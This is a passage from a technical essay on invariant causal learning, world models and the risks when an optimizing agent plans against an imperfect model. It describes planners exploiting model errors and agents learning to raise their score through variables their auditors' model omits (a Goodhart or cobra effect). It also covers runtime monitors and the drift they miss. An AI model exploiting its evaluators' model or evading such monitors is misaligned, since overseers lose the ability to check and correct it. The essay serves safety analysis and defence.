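The projection needs a list of meaningful predictors, but a model that works from camera images receives only pixels and has to learn its own features. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for such models. In one of their examples, a classifier learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and then fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every training environment. The share of cows photographed on grass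 differs between countries, so a classifier that relies on grass should fail this requirement.

Checking every possible classifier is too hard, so the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the usual training error. The penalty measures how quickly the error in each environment would change if all predictions were scaled up or down slightly. It is positive if rescaling would reduce the error in any environment.

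Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment.

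| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM was nearly as accurate as the model that never saw the colours. But Kamath and colleagues point out that the researchers chose IRM's settings using accuracy in the test environment. Someone facing a new situation would not have that information.

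Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that invariance carries over to new environments under IRM covers only linear models with enough sufficiently varied training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a linear model in which the number of environments must exceed the number of features whose relation to the label varies. With ten environments and 50 such features, for example, the solution with the lowest training error still uses some of them.

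Their nonlinear result is more worrying. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and switches to the ordinary, unreliable solution everywhere else. With 100 varying features, it can match the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million training examples, so it would pass almost any test on the training environments. In an environment far enough from all the training environments, it matches the ordinary solution on nearly every example. If the unreliable correlations also reverse strongly enough there, its error rate can exceed 97 per cent.

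The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, and training might never produce it. Still, it shows that passing in the training environments can't by itself guarantee anything about distant ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments, ordinary training should work just as well.

Kamath and colleagues found a failure in a much simpler problem, with two yes-or-no signals. One agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in every environment. The other agrees 80 and 75 per cent of the time in training but only 10 per cent in the test. Their measure of error was half the squared error:

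| | Average error in training | Error in test |
|---|---|---|
| Best invariant predictor | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the rescaling penalty | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The practical version of IRM relied even more on the unreliable second signal than ordinary training did. Its predictions satisfied the rescaling condition in both training environments, although the relation between its predictions and the label was not stable. Adding more environments in which the second signal agreed with the label more than 72 per cent of the time would not have helped. All three predictors chose the same labels and differed only in confidence, so the failure matters more for a system that acts on probabilities than for one that only needs a label. When the researchers trained neural networks on coloured digits with the same percentages, IRM and ordinary training did about equally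 well.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, published the largest early comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, each time holding out one environment for testing. When they chose the settings using only data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy, IRM 66.0 and the best method 67.2.

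On the coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8 per cent and ordinary training 52.0 when the researchers chose the settings without data from the test environment. When they used that data, IRM scored 70.2 per cent and ordinary training 58.5. IRM's advantage therefore depended on information about the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that each method assumes its own kind of invariance, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

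### Learned world models in 2026

*AnyGoal* (2026) points out that if all of a world model's training data come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the model could predict the data perfectly without learning what the actions do. The paper therefore tests models on combinations of familiar states and actions that the expert never produced. As in the example of the tables and waiters, a plan can include an unseen combination even when each part of it is familiar.

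Other results also suggest that new interventions are especially difficult. *InfluenceField* (2026) presents a world model that was 67.4 per cent accurate in familiar conditions. Its accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points in new scenes and by 7.8 points under altered interventions. Three older general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, lost between 9 and 10 points under altered interventions. The exact differences mean little because the test sets differed in size and construction, but all four models did worst under altered interventions.

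*InfluenceField* kept the kinds of question fairly close to those in training. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) changed the causal structure more directly. It trained a model on many simulated systems to predict the effects of interventions, then tested it on 1,000 systems with more variables, more links and only complex nonlinear mechanisms. The correlation between predicted and true effect sizes fell from 0.82 to 0.60, and the share of effects whose direction the model predicted correctly fell from 70 to 63 per cent. The test changed several things at once, so we can't tell which caused the decline.

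Giving a learned model an explicit causal diagram might help. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) argues that without one, the data do not determine what happens when an action changes a learned feature, so simulated alternatives may be physically impossible. But a diagram helps only if it is accurate enough, and the evidence about its accuracy is hard to interpret.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) examined 1,240 training runs to find out whether more accurate diagrams lead to better predictions in new conditions. Among comparable runs in the hardest test, errors in the diagram and errors in prediction had a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation was 0.69 for a model that received no diagram. The most likely explanation is that some datasets make both the diagram and the future hard to predict, so the correlation doesn't show that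 accurate diagrams improve predictions.

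## How an optimizing agent creates situations the tests never covered

An agent that plans with a world model chooses its own situations, favouring those where the model predicts a good result. This can take it outside the range the tests covered in three ways. It can choose plans whose results the model overestimates (selection). It can disturb a variable that the model omits, because doing so doesn't lower the plan's predicted value (indifference). It can also learn from real results to use a variable that the model lacks (feedback). However, there is a serious argument that many agents will stay in familiar situations.

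### Selecting plans that the model overrates

Suppose a planner scores 1,000 plans that are equally good. Each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0, so the scores are right on average. The plan with the highest score has the largest error, which averages 3.2 standard deviations. If the errors have a standard deviation of £20 a day, the planner will overestimate the value of the plan it chooses by about £65 a day on average.

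Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that anyone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. A high score is then more often a sign of a good plan. If the true values are also normal, with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the planner overrates the winner by

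m × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

where m is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. With σ = 1 this gives:

| Number of plans | All plans equally good | True values vary as much as the errors | True values vary three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

In the middle case, half of the winner's score is real, so a longer search still helps: the best-scoring of 1,000 plans is better than the best-scoring of 100. With other kinds of error, a longer search may not help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that, depending on how often very large errors occur, pushing the measure further can be useless or even harmful for the true goal.

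The example so far has assumed that every plan has errors of the same size, but models are usually less accurate outside the covered range. Suppose all 1,000 plans are again equally good, but ten of them lie outside the range and have errors three times as large. One of those ten then gets the top score about 77 per cent of the time, so the planner usually picks an unfamiliar plan even though its selection rule doesn't favour unfamiliar plans.

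*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates these two effects. Regressional Goodhart is the overrating that comes with any imperfect measure. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation fails, either because the model was only an approximation or because the system works differently there. For example, a planner that values every table at £10 will propose 20 tables for a pavement with room for eight. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt.

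Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how longer searches affect real planners. The planners' world models predict how camera images will change after a sequence of actions. In each round, the standard planner samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and samples again around those. The researchers ran each round's plan in a simulator. On a task of steering through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30 rounds, and it was almost useless for telling failed plans from successful ones.

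The error on that task arose because some position labels in the training data disagreed with the images. In another case, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a model of a robot arm in which a cube attaches to the arm even when the grasp misses it. A planner trained inside the model learned to rely on these missed grasps. After the researchers retrained the model and planner using real failures, missed grasps became much rarer, and success on the hard version of the task rose from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent. The same retraining with a second world model raised success from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent.

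*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is close to unavoidable in principle. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the first is actually worse. The rival café model is exploitable because it ranks the plan with three extra tables and a waiter above doing nothing, which is actually better. If a set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, any model is exploitable on that set unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all equally. Roughly, if a small change to a policy improves the predicted result but worsens the real one, the model wrongly ranks the changed policy above the original. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not help.

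These reversals may be tiny, and the theorem covers only systems with finitely many states and actions. A second result therefore limits their size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, over all states and actions. The model and reality cannot disagree about any pair of policies by more than ε in both directions if the planning horizon is at most

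½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold extends it only to 101. But δ covers every action the agent could take, including actions that appeared in none of the environments, so it can't be determined from past data alone. If the model is completely wrong about an action, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is barely more than one step.

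### Plans that disturb an omitted variable

System 2 shows how a plan can fail even if the agent compares very few options. The fitted model passed every invariance test, although it omits H, the number of coach parties, each of which adds 2 units to sales. A delivery firm then offers the café £50 a day to use its coach bay. If H falls by 10 as a result, sales fall by 20 units, or £200 a day. The model predicts no change in sales, so the agent accepts the offer and the café loses a net £150 a day.

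The agent is indifferent to the number of coaches. A plan that happened to bring in ten more would have produced an unexpected gain of the same size. Whether this indifference does harm on average therefore depends on how favourable the hidden variable already is. The owner of a café next to a coach stop may well have chosen the site for that reason, in which case most large changes would be for the worse. The same is likely in a hospital or a power grid, where people have spent years arranging conditions that no dataset records.

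The harm becomes more systematic when the omitted variable competes for resources with one in the model. Suppose each new table has to go in the coach bay and displaces one coach party. In the model, a table adds £10 in sales and the space it occupies is worth nothing, so an agent maximizing sales fills the bay. With ten tables, it expects to gain £100. The real change is 10 − 2 × 10 = −10 units, a loss of £100. The projection check from the previous section would not flag this plan, because adding ten tables is a familiar change in the recorded variables.

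### Learning to use the omitted variable

An agent that learns from its results can discover a variable it has no name for. Suppose the agent in System 2 tries offering coach drivers a free lunch, which brings in one more coach party a day and raises daily sales by 2 units. After accounting for tables, the day-to-day noise in sales has a variance of 5, so about 20 days with the offer and 20 without it give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. From then on, the agent's success depends on a variable that is missing from the model its auditors approved.

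If the owner only wants higher sales, this is good news, and the same learning would soon have shown the agent that renting out the coach bay was a mistake. It is a problem when the agent's score differs from the real goal, for instance because the lunches appear in someone else's budget. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as a form of the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty in colonial India that led people to breed cobras for the reward. In their version, an agent finds a cause that was unobserved or constant in the regulator's model of the system, and changes it to raise the score.

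Feedback can also turn a harmless hidden variable into a confounder. Suppose the agent puts out extra tables on the days when it has invited coaches. If A stands for its invitations, with variance 1 and the same average in both groups of branches, the system becomes

H := A + N₀, X := E + A + N₁ and Y := X + 2H + N₂

Within an environment, X now has variance 2 and covariance 1 with H, so the slope of Y on X is 1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2. The slope between environments is still 1. System 2 now has the same two slopes as System 1, and someone who refits the model to the new records will estimate each table's effect at twice its true value. The earlier pass was correct at the time, but the system has since changed. New tests on the new records could detect the change.

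Statisticians study a related kind of feedback called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data in response to the model's deployment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deployment as an intervention and gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose house price predictions affect sale prices. In such cases, moving from old data to deployment directly affects the target, which violates the basic condition for invariance.

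Suppose the café's agent publishes a sales forecast f each morning, and people who dislike crowds stay away when the forecast is high, so average sales are 30 − 0.5f. A forecast of 30 leads to sales of 15. Retrained on that result, the agent forecasts 15, and sales rise to 22.5. With further rounds of retraining, the forecast settles at 20, where it is correct. Researchers call this point performatively stable, because the model is calibrated to the outcomes its own use produces. If customers reacted three times as strongly, the errors would instead grow with each round.

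Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy at a stable point is also weak evidence about the effects of other actions. For example, the café's records at f = 20 would not show how many customers a forecast of 40 would drive away.

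### When acting is itself new

In System 3, a slope of 3 passed the weak invariance test although the true effect is 1. Suppose an agent now adds ten tables regardless of the weather. The model predicts that sales will rise by 30 units, but they rise by only 10. If each table costs £15 a day to staff, the agent expects a profit of £150 a day but loses £50.

The agent's first action was new because only the weather had changed the number of tables in the environments. The failure therefore didn't require a search among thousands of plans, and ten extra tables may be an ordinary number. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an equivalent example under the name causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

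Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal Goodhart can occur even when the model is correct. For example, someone who uses accurate wind measurements to decide where to build windmills may build so many that the windmills change the wind.

The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made a similar argument about the models that governments used to compare policies. In those models, the equations for consumption, investment and prices stayed fixed when policy changed. But the equations summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore their decisions, so the equations change too. Lucas stressed that this would happen even if economists had estimated the original equations without error.

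One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model, suppliers produce more when prices rise by more than they expected, because they partly mistake general inflation for higher demand for their own goods. To take some illustrative numbers, let

extra output = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2 per cent inflation throughout the recorded period, the data fit a stable line, extra output = 0.5 × inflation − 1. A government would conclude from this line that permanent inflation of 6 per cent raises output by 2 per cent, but the gain falls to zero once people expect 6 per cent inflation.

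Expected inflation plays the same role as the coach parties in System 2. It was constant in the past, the fitted line omits it, and the policy changes it. Data from periods with different expected inflation would have revealed the problem, because the line's height would have differed between periods. Lucas saw a hint of this in how forecasters kept adjusting their equations to match recent errors. The adjustments made short-term forecasts good, but he argued that this was no evidence that the same models could evaluate policies.

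It is less clear how much the critique matters in practice. Marcellino and Salmon observe that some economists accept it almost without question, while many others ignore it. The critique applies only where people or other agents adapt, so it doesn't apply to the weather at the café. Lucas also allowed that prediction could be possible when a government announces a rule and people understand it, because past data may then show how their decisions vary with the rule.

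### The case for staying on familiar ground

Many useful plans only combine changes that the environments already contained. An agent choosing a number of tables from two to five doesn't need to extrapolate if café managers have already tried every number in that range for their own reasons. Searching through more plans is dangerous only if the model makes large errors on some of them. If its error is at most £5 a day for every available plan, the chosen plan is at most £10 a day worse than the best one, however many plans the agent compares.

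A correct mechanism has no such errors to exploit, however much the agent changes the inputs. As the previous section showed, the causal slope in System 1 holds for any number of extra tables if the mechanism stays linear.

Designers can also limit the set of actions a planner considers. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot planner that samples only actions near the one its existing policy would take, and reports that this reduces but does not eliminate exploitation of the world model. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves that, for the candidates a planner samples first, the model's error can exceed its error on the training skills only by an amount that depends on how far the candidates differ from those skills. This limit no longer applies directly once the planner starts refining its search, which is when selection begins.

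Tian and colleagues found mixed results when they tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. They measured the share of problems that some round of the search had solved but the final plan failed. This share was between 14 and 68 per cent in seven combinations. In the other six it was at most 8 per cent, and in two of those it was zero, so heavy optimisation against an imperfect model can be harmless.

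Restricting every action to the range of the training data helped only partly. On the task with the two rooms, it reduced the share from 52 to 37 per cent. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, where only 3 per cent of actions had been outside that range, the share stayed at 16 per cent. There the planner had combined familiar actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. A defence therefore has to cover combinations of actions as well as individual ones, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of a plan.

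All this is a good reason to trust a program that can only set the number of tables. It is a much weaker reason to trust a general agent that can also sign contracts and write to coach companies, because nobody can list in advance which hidden variables its actions might affect.

### Whether a robust agent must know the causes

A more ambitious defence is that an agent with a long record of coping with change should already have the variables that matter in its world model. It relies on *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to that environment.

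The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to open a terrace. Opening gains 2 on a warm day and loses 1 on a cold one, so it is worthwhile if the chance of warmth exceeds 1/3. An experimenter makes the day warm with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and the agent knows q. If the agent starts opening the terrace when q reaches 1/6, it must be acting as if an ordinary day is warm with probability 0.2, because 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.2 = 1/3. With enough such experiments on every variable, an observer can work out the whole causal diagram and its probabilities.

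The recovered model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally. When the agent falls slightly short of the best possible result, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can make good decisions under such changes. The theorem also covers variables the agent can't observe, because the environment in the proof includes all common causes.

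Its premises are demanding, however, because the agent must perform well under every mixture of local interventions on any variable, including hidden ones. A local intervention sets or transforms one variable regardless of the others' values. In System 2, the agent must therefore handle changes in the number of coach parties, which no past environment contained, so success in those environments does not satisfy the premise. Richens and Everitt accept that an agent cannot learn a causal model, or generalise in this way, if its training data don't determine one.

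The theorem also requires that some change in the environment would alter the best decision. An agent that only chooses the number of tables in System 2 fails this condition. Coach parties add the same amount to sales however many tables there are, so the best number of tables never depends on them. The agent can therefore be perfectly robust without modeling coaches. If it also controlled the coach bay, its best decision would depend on the coaches.

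The proof also assumes that the agent's decision affects its reward directly, without first changing the environment, as when someone labels images or forecasts sales. An agent that drives coaches away breaks this assumption, because it changes the environment and its reward then depends on the result. Richens and Everitt say that their theorems don't cover such decisions, but they expect that the theorems can be extended, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title states that the result holds "even under mediation", so this gap may already have closed. Even if it has, the requirement of robustness to changes in hidden variables would remain an obstacle.

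*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that looks only one step ahead can make optimal decisions without having learned how its actions change the state of the world. Success at short tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent understands the long-term effects of its plans.

Where its premises hold, the theorem describes what the agent has learned, which is a problem for auditors because it may differ from the world model in a safety proof. An agent that has adapted to every change in the number of coaches has learned about coaches even if the verified model omits them, and it is well placed to use them. This knowledge protects against indifference but makes exploitation through feedback easier.

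### Predicting an agent from what it has done

An observer might still be able to use an agent's past behaviour to rule out some of its future choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out when this is possible. It assumes that the agent maximises expected reward according to a causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the model.

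In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the data, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients taking a second drug that always keeps their blood pressure good. Two causal models fit the data exactly. Under one, treatment 1 will work for 80 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, so the AI should choose treatment 1. Under the other, treatment 1 will work for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent, so it should choose treatment 0. The AI may have learned either model, so we can't tell from the data which treatment it will prefer.

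Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling a choice out. In this example, treatment 1 is certain to look better to the AI if

P₁(good pressure and success) + P₀(good pressure and failure) > 1

where the subscript is the treatment given. In the data, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Among them treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time, so the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the observer can rule out nothing. If the success rates among such patients were the same but more than two thirds of all patients had good blood pressure, the sum would exceed 1. The more common the new situation was in the old data, the more past behaviour reveals about it.

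Bellot and colleagues also show that watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of models it might have learned, which can make more of its choices predictable. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable will change, and not how, an observer can't rule out any decision from past behaviour, however much of it they have seen. Observers often face a similar problem when an agent creates its own new situations, because they don't know which hidden variables its next plan will change.

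### Evidence that is still missing

The planning experiments show that search can find errors in learned models, but the researchers did not first test those models for invariance across environments. They also did not deliberately hide a confounder, and the errors they identified came from wrong labels and falsely predicted contact between objects. The gene and light-tunnel experiments in earlier sections used varied environments, but the researchers chose the interventions, and no agent was searching for a high score. Neither kind of experiment measures how often a model that has passed an invariance test fails once an agent optimises against it.

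The evidence on feedback is even weaker. The cobra story may not be true. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cautions that its models were not powerful enough to manipulate their scores deliberately, so its results may not apply to more capable systems.

The light tunnel would suit a direct test because its causal structure is known. Researchers could hide one of the real causes, fit a model to environments that never change that cause, and confirm that the model passes the invariance test. They could then let a planner control the tunnel, first through only the recorded settings and later through the hidden one as well, while gradually lengthening its search. Comparing predicted and measured light at each stage would show how much of the prediction error comes from longer searches and how much from the wider choice of actions.

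## Testing new conditions, limiting the agent and monitoring it in use

Without such a test, nobody can say how often a model that passed will fail once an agent plans with it. The agent's owner can still run new experiments to cover more of its possible actions, restrict its plans to what earlier environments covered, or watch for failures while the agent is running.

### Choosing new experiments

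The owner first lists what the agent can do and writes each action as an intervention on the recorded variables. The projection check from the section on the covered range then shows which actions differ from every past environment. For the café with the coach bay, the list might begin like this:

| Action | Change in the records | Has an environment contained it? | Before allowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
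| Put one more table on the pavement | One more table | Yes | Nothing |
| Put one table in the coach bay | One more table | Only on paper | Try it for some days |
| Open an hour longer | One more hour | No | Try it for some days |
| Lease out the coach bay for ten years | None | No | Close the bay briefly before signing |

The list should describe actions physically, because a table in the coach bay and one on the pavement look the same in the records. In System 2, where coach parties are the hidden variable, a table in the bay displaces one party, so sales fall by £10 a day instead of rising by £10. Comparing 20 trial days with 20 ordinary days gives the owner about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between forecast and result. The trial costs about £200 in all, whereas an agent that filled the bay with ten tables would lose £100 every day.

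When there are too many candidate experiments to run them all, the order matters. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, choose each experiment using the results of the previous ones. Their method starts with all sets of predictors and repeats three steps:

1. Change one variable and collect new data.
2. Rerun invariant causal prediction on all the data so far, testing only the sets that survived the previous round.
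3. Use the surviving sets to choose the next variable to change.

Changing a direct cause of the target is especially informative because every set that omits it then fails (given enough data), so the method tries to pick direct causes. One rule compares the target's distribution before and after an experiment on a variable, and drops the variable if the distribution hasn't changed, since the variable then isn't upstream of the target. Another rule skips any variable in fewer than half of the surviving sets, since a true cause should appear in at least half. A third considers only variables that help predict the target when all the others are known.

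The method applies the Bonferroni correction across rounds, so with 50 rounds and an overall error limit of 5 per cent, each round uses a significance level of 0.1 per cent.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml simulated 300 linear systems of 12 variables. Over the first 20 experiments, most of their policies identified the causes faster than random choice, and their advantage grew with the number of observations per experiment. The first rule worked well at every sample size. The third rule started well but often got stuck, because it never tested a true cause that its initial regression had missed. Random choice was the most robust policy when the number of experiments was unlimited.

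They also compared the method with ABCD, a Bayesian method that chooses experiments using a probability distribution over causal diagrams. ABCD's estimates were closer to the true set of causes in the first few rounds, but they included more false causes and never fully matched the true set. Active invariant causal prediction often identified no causes at first, then approached the true set while staying within its error limit. Both methods choose which variable to change. *Interventions, Where and How?* (Tigas, Annadani and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that also chooses the value to set it to.

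Gamella and Heinze-Deml's theory assumes that no confounder is hidden, so an analyst looking for hidden variables has to use the method differently, by watching for a round in which no set of variables is stable across the environments. Further experiments can't reverse that result, because a set that is unstable across some environments stays unstable when more are added.

Some actions are too dangerous to try even once, such as an untested drug dose or a switching sequence that might black out a power grid. A small or short trial is sometimes possible, but its results may not hold for a larger or longer one. Closing the coach bay for a day would show that sales depend on coaches, but not whether coach firms would move their stop to another town after a month of closure.

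Experimenters can't deliberately target a variable that nobody has thought of, but a varied set of experiments may still disturb it by accident, as the table in the coach bay did. If each kind of experiment had an independent 5 per cent chance of moving the hidden variable far enough to notice, 20 different kinds would have a 64 per cent chance of exposing it. Repeating one kind 20 times would estimate that experiment's effect more precisely but might never move the hidden variable.

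### Keeping plans close to the data

Where experiments are too dangerous or expensive, the owner can keep the agent away from unfamiliar plans. A strict limit forbids any plan outside the covered range. A softer one subtracts a penalty that grows with the model's likely error. This second approach is common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data without trying anything out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the predicted reward r for taking action a in state s with

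r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the agent's caution. On two simulated robot tasks that differed from the task behind the recorded data, the penalised method scored higher than the same method without the penalty. It also beat the best recorded run, so a penalty need not confine an agent to copying the past.

A cautious agent will reject some good plans. In the earlier example with tables and waiters, the forecast for adding two tables without a waiter could be wrong by up to about £9 a day. Suppose the model predicts a profit of £20 a day for that plan and £12 for the familiar plan of adding two tables and a waiter, whose forecast is reliable. With a penalty equal to the largest possible error, the scores are £11 and £12, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. If both forecasts were correct, the owner earns £8 a day less than the other plan would have brought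 in.

If every plan's penalty is at least as large as the model's error on it, the agent loses at most twice the penalty of the best plan, which is £18 here. This is because the chosen plan is worth at least its own score, which is at least as high as the best plan's score, and the best plan is worth at most its score plus twice its penalty. If the best plan has no penalty, the agent loses nothing.

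This depends on u covering the model's real error, but a hidden variable can make u far too small. For example, leasing out the coach bay would bring in £50 a day and cost £200 in sales, but it doesn't change the number of tables, so its distance from the data is zero and no value of λ would discourage it.

Estimating u from disagreement between several models doesn't solve the problem if they all learned from the same records. None of them has a variable for coaches, so they would all agree that the lease is profitable. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic similarly expected a collection of neural networks to share the misleading correlations that a single one learns.

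Limits on the agent's physical actions are more reliable here than distances between recorded variables. An agent that can only put tables on the pavement can't lease out the bay, whatever variables its model omits. But this limit also prevents the agent from signing any useful contracts.

### Testing the model while the agent acts

Some gaps will remain, so the owner can compare each forecast with what happens and switch the agent to a safe mode if the two differ too much. At the café, safe mode might mean the usual number of tables and no new contracts.

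The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes several robot systems that make this comparison while the robot moves. One, Check-VLA, uses a separate world model whose parameters stay fixed, so the standard of comparison doesn't change with the robot's behaviour.

Running an ordinary significance test every day would give too many false alarms, because each test is another chance for one to occur. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied how to monitor AI systems that grade other systems' answers. Repeated z-tests raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67 per cent from another. A test designed for repeated checks raised one on about 3 per cent.

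Such a test works like a series of bets against the world model. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets its whole current stake on each observation, at odds that would give no profit on average if the model were right. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) sets the alarm to go off when the stake reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, a correct model has at most a probability α of ever causing an alarm, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often someone checks it.

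Take System 2 again, where the unexplained part of sales has a variance of 5 in units of £10, and suppose the owner wants to detect a fall of 2 units a day. If r is the day's sales minus the forecast, the best bet multiplies the stake by

exp(−0.4r − 0.4)

If a day's sales match the forecast, the stake is multiplied by 0.67, and if they are 2 units below it, the stake is multiplied by 1.49. If average sales have fallen by 2 units, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.4 a day. With a false alarm limit of 1 per cent, the stake must reach 100 to raise an alarm, which takes about ln(100)/0.4, or 12 days. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses the same formula for a drifting classifier, where the evidence grows by 0.05 per observation and the delay is about 92 observations.

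For a fall of δ units, the daily growth is δ²/10:

| Fall in daily sales | Daily growth in log stake | Approximate days to alarm | Sales lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | 40 | 1 | £200 |
| £20 | 0.4 | 12 | £240 |
| £10 | 0.1 | 46 | £460 |
| £5 | 0.025 | 184 | £920 |

Halving the fall makes the delay before the alarm four times as long, so the total loss over that time doubles. A small, lasting fall can therefore cause a larger total loss than a sudden large one, which the monitor detects on the first day.

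These delays assume that the monitor bets on a fall of the right size. If the owner doesn't know the size, the monitor can divide its stake equally between, say, six different bets. The total is always at least a sixth of what the best bet alone would have earned, so detecting the £20 fall takes about ln(600)/0.4, or 16 days. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) use a more general mixture and prove that, in the long run, its evidence grows at least as fast as that of any single bet in the mixture. In 925 tests across 23 simulated environments, their monitor detected errors faster than existing ones.

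A second problem is that the stake shrinks while the model is right. After 50 normal days, its logarithm would have fallen by about 20. If a £20 fall then began, the stake would need another 50 days to return to its starting value. *E-detectors* (2022) develops tests for changes that begin partway through, with explicit limits on the average delay. The café's owner could also start a fresh test whenever the agent adopts a new plan. If 20 plans share the 1 per cent limit, each test's stake must reach 2,000, and the delay rises from 12 to 19 days.

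### What a monitor can miss

The monitor also has to track the right information. In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, an agent moves left or right along a line, and its model predicts that each move succeeds with probability 0.75, give or take 0.1. An unmodelled wind raises the success rate to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. If the agent moves in both directions equally often, 75 per cent of its moves still succeed, as predicted. To be able to detect the wind, the monitor therefore has to record the direction of each move as well as whether it succeeded.

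Because the margin is 0.1, a wind that changed each success rate by only 0.05 would leave both inside the permitted range, so the monitor shouldn't raise an alarm. The lack of an alarm does no harm if the safety proof covers the whole range.

Real data can also break the assumptions behind the false alarm limit. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, monitored a system that corrects forecasts of quantities such as traffic and electricity use. Their test assumes that the order of the observations carries no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On real data it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although its intended limit of 5 per cent would allow false alarms in only about seven.

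When Han and Qu ran the full system on artificial data with no drift, all 60 runs raised false alarms because the system's corrections kept changing the errors that the monitor tracked. On the weather data, the automatic response to an alarm increased the total error of one forecasting model from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1, and it made the corrections to two other models diverge in all six runs. The divergence disappeared when the correct values arrived with a delay, so the exact failure may be specific to this design.

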